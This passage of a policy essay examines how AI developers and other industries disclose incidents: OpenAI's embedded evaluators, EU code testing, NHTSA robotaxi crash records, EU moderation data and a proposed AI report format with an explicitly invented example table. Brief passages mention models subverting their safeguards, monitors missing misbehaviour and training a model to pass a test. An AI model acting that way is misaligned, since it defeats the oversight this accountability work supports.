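OpenAI's first agreements suggest what the terms might be. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors who will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI presents this as part of its commitments under the accord, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive,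 according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what its staff can access for six weeks from early December. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also study selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce could apply the rule of three to the transcripts only if it can draw them at random from the full set.

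METR's assignment comes closest to a test of completeness. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the transcripts, see what the monitors recorded and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. METR could estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors missed if it checked a random sample of the transcripts they did not flag.

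Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its report *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One claim it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. Apollo can't prove from a sample that there were no such attempts, but it could set an upper limit on how often they occur in the activity that OpenAI logs.

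OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information before publishing its findings. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders have no other way to check those models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

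Apollo has similar rights, and OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could matter a great deal for unlogged activity, because if an engineer mentions that a system keeps no records, Apollo may find it hard to prove this from the records that do exist. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

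At Anthropic, METR has more access and will publish its risk assessments, subject to some redactions.

OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, equipment and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment from it. METR can afford to turn down developers' money because it raises funds elsewhere. It received commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few evaluators can raise that much, so many of the accord's auditors will probably depend on fees from the companies they audit.

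An audit can still be useful if the auditor is paid a fee. In September, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, as well as other significant business with the developer, but it does not rule out a fixed fee. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's right to request redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

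Evaluators can have other conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire's assessment is mainly meant for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. This arrangement may be a good way to make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to rely on the results.

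Unpaid evaluators still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and the two have not settled the details of a larger assessment planned for 2027.

### External assessment under the EU code

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice must normally have independent experts test its most capable models for large-scale risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to or safer than one whose risks it has already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early and found no qualified experts.

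The code requires the developer to give these evaluators adequate access, information and time. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs or the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the same test next time. The evaluators' reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's report on the model, as far as confidentiality allows. The public may receive only a summary, and the developer can remove sensitive passages from it.

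The code sets no fee, but evaluators must not depend financially on the developer. This seems to allow an ordinary fee from one client among many, but not a contract the evaluator could not afford to lose.

The AI Act goes further than the code. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access, including to source code. The Commission does not need the developer's consent, whereas OpenAI's assessors do. But both the Act and the code are mainly concerned with testing the model. An evaluator could measure how easily users can get a model to help with a cyberattack without checking how many of last year's attacks are missing from the developer's incident log.

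## Reporting formats that outsiders could use to find problems

An auditor who can read a developer's logs may discover that its published count leaves incidents out. Everyone else can see only what the developer publishes, so how much they can discover depends on the report's format.

| Format | What outsiders could find | What they would still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative statement | A company has no procedure for a known danger | The procedure exists but doesn't work | Low: staff time |
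| Bare total | A very large jump, as with the NSA's call records | The reason for the jump, or one grave event among many small ones | Low, if the company already keeps count |
| Total with denominators and breakdowns | A rising rate, or one category that does much worse than the rest | Events nobody detected, and the cause of any single event | Moderate: consistent records of all activity |
| Event-level records | The same fault in several events, late reports, duplicates | Events below the reporting threshold, and how common the fault is | About two hours of staff time per US crash report, plus some risk to privacy |
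| Full records shown to selected reviewers | Misleading summaries and wrongly classified events, if the reviewers may publish them | Activity nobody logged, and any mistakes the reviewers make | High: months of skilled work and a risk of leaks |

Which row is most useful depends partly on the reader's purpose. Someone looking for a software fault needs descriptions of individual events, while a passenger choosing between two robotaxi companies needs a rate.

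### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes a record of each reported crash that involves an automated vehicle. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, covers fully automated systems, such as those in robotaxis, and driver assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human watches the road. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It must report serious crashes, such as those with a death, a hospital visit or an inflated airbag, within five days of learning of them. For fully automated cars, companies must also report many crashes that only damaged property.

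Each NHTSA crash record includes the company, the model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and a written account. The agency adds an identifier that links reports about the same crash, so readers can usually remove duplicates, which they can't usually do with the anonymised state reports on AI incidents.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one account from September 2026, with the day and street names masked. By Waymo's account, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed three lanes at high speed towards one of its robotaxis, which was slowing down. The SUV's driver went to hospital. In a total published without such accounts, this would appear only as one more serious crash involving Waymo.

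NHTSA has found faults by reading such records together. These records prompted the investigation behind its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covered about 2.4 million Teslas. In May 2026 the agency opened another investigation after identifying 16 crashes of cars with Avride's software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Some of the cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles. Avride replied that its incidents had become steadily rarer relative to its mileage. That may well be true, but in August it recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding, a fault nobody could have found from a falling crash rate.

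The records can also expose slow reporting because they include both the month of the crash and the date of the report. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had opened an audit after finding numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. For most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of fully automated cars to withhold every account. So when Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) appeared, readers could not tell who was at fault in the crashes.

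Tesla later released the accounts of all 17 crashes it had reported by then, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* lists one by one. They divide roughly as follows:

| What happened, by Tesla's account | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was standing still | 8 |
| The software hit a fixed object or a parked vehicle | 5 |
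| A remote human operator drove the car into something | 2 |
| Other (a dog ran into the road; a tyre burst) | 2 |

In both remote-operator crashes, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. One operator then drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and the other hit a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also highlighted both crashes. The records listed the automated system as engaged in all 17 crashes, so without the written accounts, readers would have blamed the software for these two as well.

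Redactions in AI developers' risk reports probably tend to hide bad news, but Tesla's redactions mostly hid good news. Electrek had long criticised Tesla's secrecy and called it a "self-inflicted wound".

Outsiders can use even redacted records of individual incidents in ways they could not use an annual total. Tesla still withholds most details of crashes involving its driver assistance systems, but Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* is matching the redacted crash records with fatal crashes that the news covered as ordinary accidents.

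### Crashes and near misses outside the records

A company has to report a crash only once it has learned of it. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, cites federal investigators' findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver assistance system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when the investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up the data collection to report crashes. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better data connections may report more crashes simply because it learns of more of them. Similarly, an AI developer that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents.

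Consumer Reports wants to require any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify crashes. NHTSA kept its existing rule in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), noting that the rule already covers information from any source. But a company can still avoid learning about a crash by not looking at its own data. Consumer Reports' proposal would suit AI developers well, because most of their models run on computers they control or rent.

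Until June 2025, companies also had to file every month, even if they had nothing new to report. NHTSA dropped this rule to save work. Now an outsider who sees no report can't tell whether the company had no crashes or failed to file. A signed report of zero crashes takes a few minutes and makes somebody responsible for the claim.

The most serious gap is near misses. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California had barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. Waymo said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. NHTSA's definition of a crash requires a physical impact, so Waymo did not have to report these events, and nobody could have learned of the problem from the public crash record. NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies.

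### What mileage adds

NHTSA does not collect mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates from its records. The agency describes the records as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. Waymo publishes its own mileage, 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and crash rates for five areas. The number of injury crashes below follows from multiplying the two:

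| Area | Million miles | Injury crashes (approximate) | Per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 182 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Atlanta has the fewest injury crashes but the second-highest rate, so a reader who saw only the raw counts would have no reason to suspect a problem there. But with only seven crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7, so Atlanta may not be worse than the other areas.

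Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The breakdown by crash type shows where they did less well. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The 82% reduction depends partly on Waymo's choices. About 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. This adjustment seems reasonable, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police statistics on human drivers exclude such vehicles too.

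Waymo publishes the NHTSA report numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check these choices by looking up the crashes it excluded. The results may not apply to all roads. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives a smaller reduction and singles out Austin, where Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses may count different kinds of crash.

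A denominator also helps readers judge a report of zero incidents. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) covers a figure that Tesla gave investors in July. NHTSA has no category of "notable" incidents, but suppose the term means injury crashes. At the human rate in Waymo's table, a fleet would average 1.4 such crashes over 380,000 miles and would have none about 24% of the time. At Waymo's rate, it would have none about 78% of the time. The likelihood ratio for human-level safety over Waymo-level safety is therefore 0.24 / 0.78, or about 0.3. This is mildly reassuring, but much less than "zero" suggests. A month earlier, Senator Markey's office (2026) had complained to NHTSA of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's own safety figures.

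### The European database of moderation decisions

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms publish totals in a common template. All but the smallest companies also send the European Commission a record of each decision to remove or restrict content, which the Commission puts in a public database. Each record includes the type of restriction, the reason for it, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

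In *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs examined 156 million of these records and found that TikTok had made over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. The difference could mean that TikTok's users break more rules, that TikTok is stricter or that X misses more, but outsiders can ask both companies to explain it. X also reported using no automation, unlike most of its competitors.

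*The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), by Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci, compared 353 million records from eight platforms with the platforms' transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The researchers needed no access to the companies for this check, which works because a company that publishes the same activity in two forms has to keep them consistent. The check cannot detect decisions that a company leaves out of both.

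The researchers also found that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms had to report. Anthropic made a similar complaint when it filed its completed templates in February 2026, writing that the format is "not always suitable" for Claude.ai and that it had supplied data as far as applicable and practicable.

The template suits services where users post things for others to see, but most conversations with Claude are private. Anthropic reported on its actions against accounts, its detection systems, and the web addresses its search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction. Adding blocked addresses to banned accounts would make little sense, because blocking an address protects users from a harmful site and banning an account stops a user who breaks the rules. A template for chatbots would need separate fields for forbidden requests, harmful answers and banned accounts.

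### Written answers under the G7 framework

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies, has a voluntary reporting framework for organisations that develop or use advanced AI. The OECD has run it since February 2025. Organisations answer 39 questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, reviews the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. It also draws on a survey of 110 people in the field and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten did some of each. This makes it hard to compare two companies' safety tests, for example, because one may describe a policy and the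 other a product.

Many of the questions asked whether an organisation does something, without asking for details. Organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. A third of them relied heavily on links to other pages, which their owners can change later.

Some developers of large models gave less detail than they could have and pointed readers to their own published documents. Bogen and colleagues found it paradoxical that the companies under the most scrutiny, with the most staff to answer, could disclose less. Competition and the risk of lawsuits may explain this, since an open-ended question lets a company choose the safest true answer.

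A developer whose tests miss most dangers can honestly write that it tests its models for danger, so L is close to one for that answer. Still, organisations told the researchers that writing the answers helped them find gaps and clarify who was responsible for what, and business customers can use the framework to learn what to ask a supplier. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding figures, minimum expectations for each answer, and a note on whether anyone independent has checked the answer.

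### What a better AI report would contain

AI developers ban millions of accounts but report few incidents, so the two need different formats. Bans are better reported as totals with breakdowns, because nobody could read 11 million individual entries and many would concern private conversations. Each incident needs its own record with a permanent identifier. A report that outsiders could use to find problems would contain seven things.

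1. *Fixed definitions.* The developer should define each count so that two strangers would classify the same event in the same way. NHTSA defines a crash broadly so that companies rarely have to make subjective judgements. A developer could similarly count every case in which a model accesses an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage.
2. *A log of changes, with earlier years restated.* When NHTSA added a $1,000 damage threshold for some crashes in 2025, it moved the older data to a separate archive. Readers who want a long trend have to adjust for the change themselves. An AI developer can usually do this for them by applying the new rule to its old records.
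3. *At least two counting units.* For bans, these could be accounts and conversations. For break-ins by a model, they could be incidents, test runs and outside systems affected.
4. *Denominators.* Each total needs the amount of activity that could have produced it, such as active accounts for bans or test runs with internet access for break-ins.
5. *How each incident came to light, and how long that took.* The record for the false tip to the Philadelphia police would give 72 days between the event and its discovery. If outsiders discover most incidents first, the developer's monitoring is probably poor.
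6. *What the developer does not monitor.* It should estimate the share of activity that no filter or reviewer covers, and say whether that share is growing. The FBI could not have listed its filter searches, because it didn't know they were a gap, but a developer knows which customers have opted out of monitoring.
7. *Marked redactions with reasons.* NHTSA fixed in advance the three fields that companies may ask to withhold, and it marks each redaction in the data. An AI developer should add whether the missing passage would make a reader more or less worried. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report would have learned from such a note that the monitoring looked weaker in the full version.

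Like the 100 indicators that Bommasani and colleagues proposed, these requirements would be the same for every developer, but they go further.

### The ban total rewritten

The table below applies this form to Anthropic's ban total. Everything in it except the two published totals is invented, including the change of definition, under which Anthropic starts to count accounts that it blocks before their first message.

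| Item | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts, as published | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Banned accounts, under the 2026 definition | 2.0 million | 11.4 million |
| – blocked before their first message | 0.55 million | 3.1 million |
| – in an unsupported region | 0.35 million | 6.2 million |
| – for breaking the Usage Policy | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Monitored conversations | 5 billion | 10 billion |
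| Conversations in which Anthropic detected a violation | 3 million | 6 million |
| Share of monitored conversations with a violation, from a random sample | 0.10% | 0.25% |
| Usage Policy bans that began with a tip from outside | 10% | 30% |
| Median time from first violation to ban | 2 days | 9 days |
| Conversations that nobody monitors | 0.5 billion | 3 billion |
| Redactions | None | One: detection rate for cyberattacks, withheld to avoid helping attackers. The figure would make readers more worried. |

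The published totals rose eightfold, but under a consistent definition the rise is less than sixfold, and most of it comes from regional blocking. Bans for breaking the Usage Policy roughly doubled, as did the number of conversations. A reader who saw only the totals might suspect a wave of misuse. Adding the breakdown and the number of conversations would be enough for that reader to conclude that little had changed.

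The sample contradicts this. Violations rose from about 5 million conversations (0.10% of 5 billion) to 25 million (0.25% of 10 billion), while Anthropic detected 3 million and then 6 million. If all of those were real violations, its detection rate fell from 60% to 24%. The slower bans and the larger share of outside tips also suggest that detection got worse. In this invented case, the alarming total of 11.4 million would have drawn attention to regional blocking, when the real problem was that the filters missed most of the misuse.

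### Objections to publishing more

Event-level records raise greater privacy concerns than totals do. Journalists at Electrek could match redacted crash records with news stories, and a victim's neighbour or employer could do the same. NHTSA withholds the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, but this evidently does not prevent matching. A conversation with a chatbot before a suicide is more private than a crash on a public road, so a developer should leave out the place and give only the quarter or year. It can usually publish much more about a break-in at a company.

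Attackers would benefit most from the sixth item, the list of what nobody monitors. A developer could publish the unmonitored share of activity immediately, give auditors the details, and name the affected systems only after it has begun monitoring them. The public would then learn that the share had grown, from 9% to 23% in the invented table, without learning which systems were still unmonitored.

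Companies often overstate the danger that reporting poses to trade secrets. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if competitors could read its accounts of crashes, while those competitors were publishing their own. Regulators could therefore ask whether any comparable company already publishes the information. The number of conversations is more sensitive, since it would help competitors estimate a developer's market share. A developer could instead publish rates, or set the first period's count to 100 and report later counts relative to it. Either would still let readers follow the trend.

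NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours and costs about $253 in labour. The whole programme costs around 110 companies a total of $2.4 million a year, an average of $22,000 each. An AI incident would often take much longer to describe, because an engineer may need days to reconstruct what a model did. The random sample would probably be the most expensive part. If people spent a minute reading each conversation in a sample of 200,000, the work would take over 3,300 hours, though software could do most of the reading.

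Large developers have the resources to do this, but a start-up with ten employees might not. It could report incidents individually and skip the sample until it has more users. Bogen and colleagues also recommend different guidance for small companies, which often lacked the staff to answer all 39 questions.

Gaming is harder to prevent. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how more products listed sesame as an ingredient after the United States began to require labels for it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. AI developers could similarly bury a serious break-in among hundreds of trivial incidents. Readers could identify the serious incident if each record included the harm and the number of systems affected, but not if the developer published only a total.

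A developer could also improve its apparent detection rate by defining violations so narrowly that its filters catch nearly all of them. Outsiders would be more likely to notice this if several figures had to be consistent with each other. In the rewritten table, for instance, a developer that claimed a high detection rate would have trouble explaining why so many bans began with outside tips.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

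A developer could publish all of this without changing what it does. In *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (2019), Christopher Parsons studied the reports that telecommunications companies voluntarily publish about government demands for customer data, and concluded that they were only partially effective. Companies might change how they presented the information in response to readers' concerns, but the reports did not necessarily change how governments behaved.

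Social media companies responded similarly to pressure. Bommasani and colleagues describe how campaign groups ranked platforms on their openness, and how Twitter improved its reports after two research organisations published a guide to good practice. This is evidence that outside pressure can improve reports, but not that it makes platforms safer. The improvement may not last. Far fewer major platforms started new voluntary reports after 2021, and Twitter, by then called X, stopped updating its transparency site.

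Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why compulsory disclosure can also fail. Lawmakers may require information that doesn't serve their stated goal, nobody may check whether it is true, and recipients may be unable to act on it. They wrote about AI training data, but all three problems also apply to incident counts. For example, an annual total of four incidents can't help a customer choose a safer model if the state removes the developers' names.

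Their main evidence on enforcement comes from food labels. US regulators tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped these tests, and between 1998 and 2008 the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Throughout this time, companies published precise numbers in a standard format, which would have met several of the requirements for a better AI report.

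Honest disclosure can also cost a company more than silence. California's training data law, AB 2013, doesn't designate an agency to enforce it, and Shen and colleagues put the likely penalty at up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books could face a far more expensive lawsuit. Companies have the same reason to withhold incident reports, which a victim's lawyers could use as evidence. SB 53's larger fines are a better deterrent, but only if someone discovers that a report is missing.

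The crash records have had the clearest effect on conduct. They gave NHTSA the evidence to open an investigation into Avride, which recalled its cars three and a half months later. But NHTSA could also demand more information and order a recall if it found a defect. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power to make a developer withdraw or repair a model.
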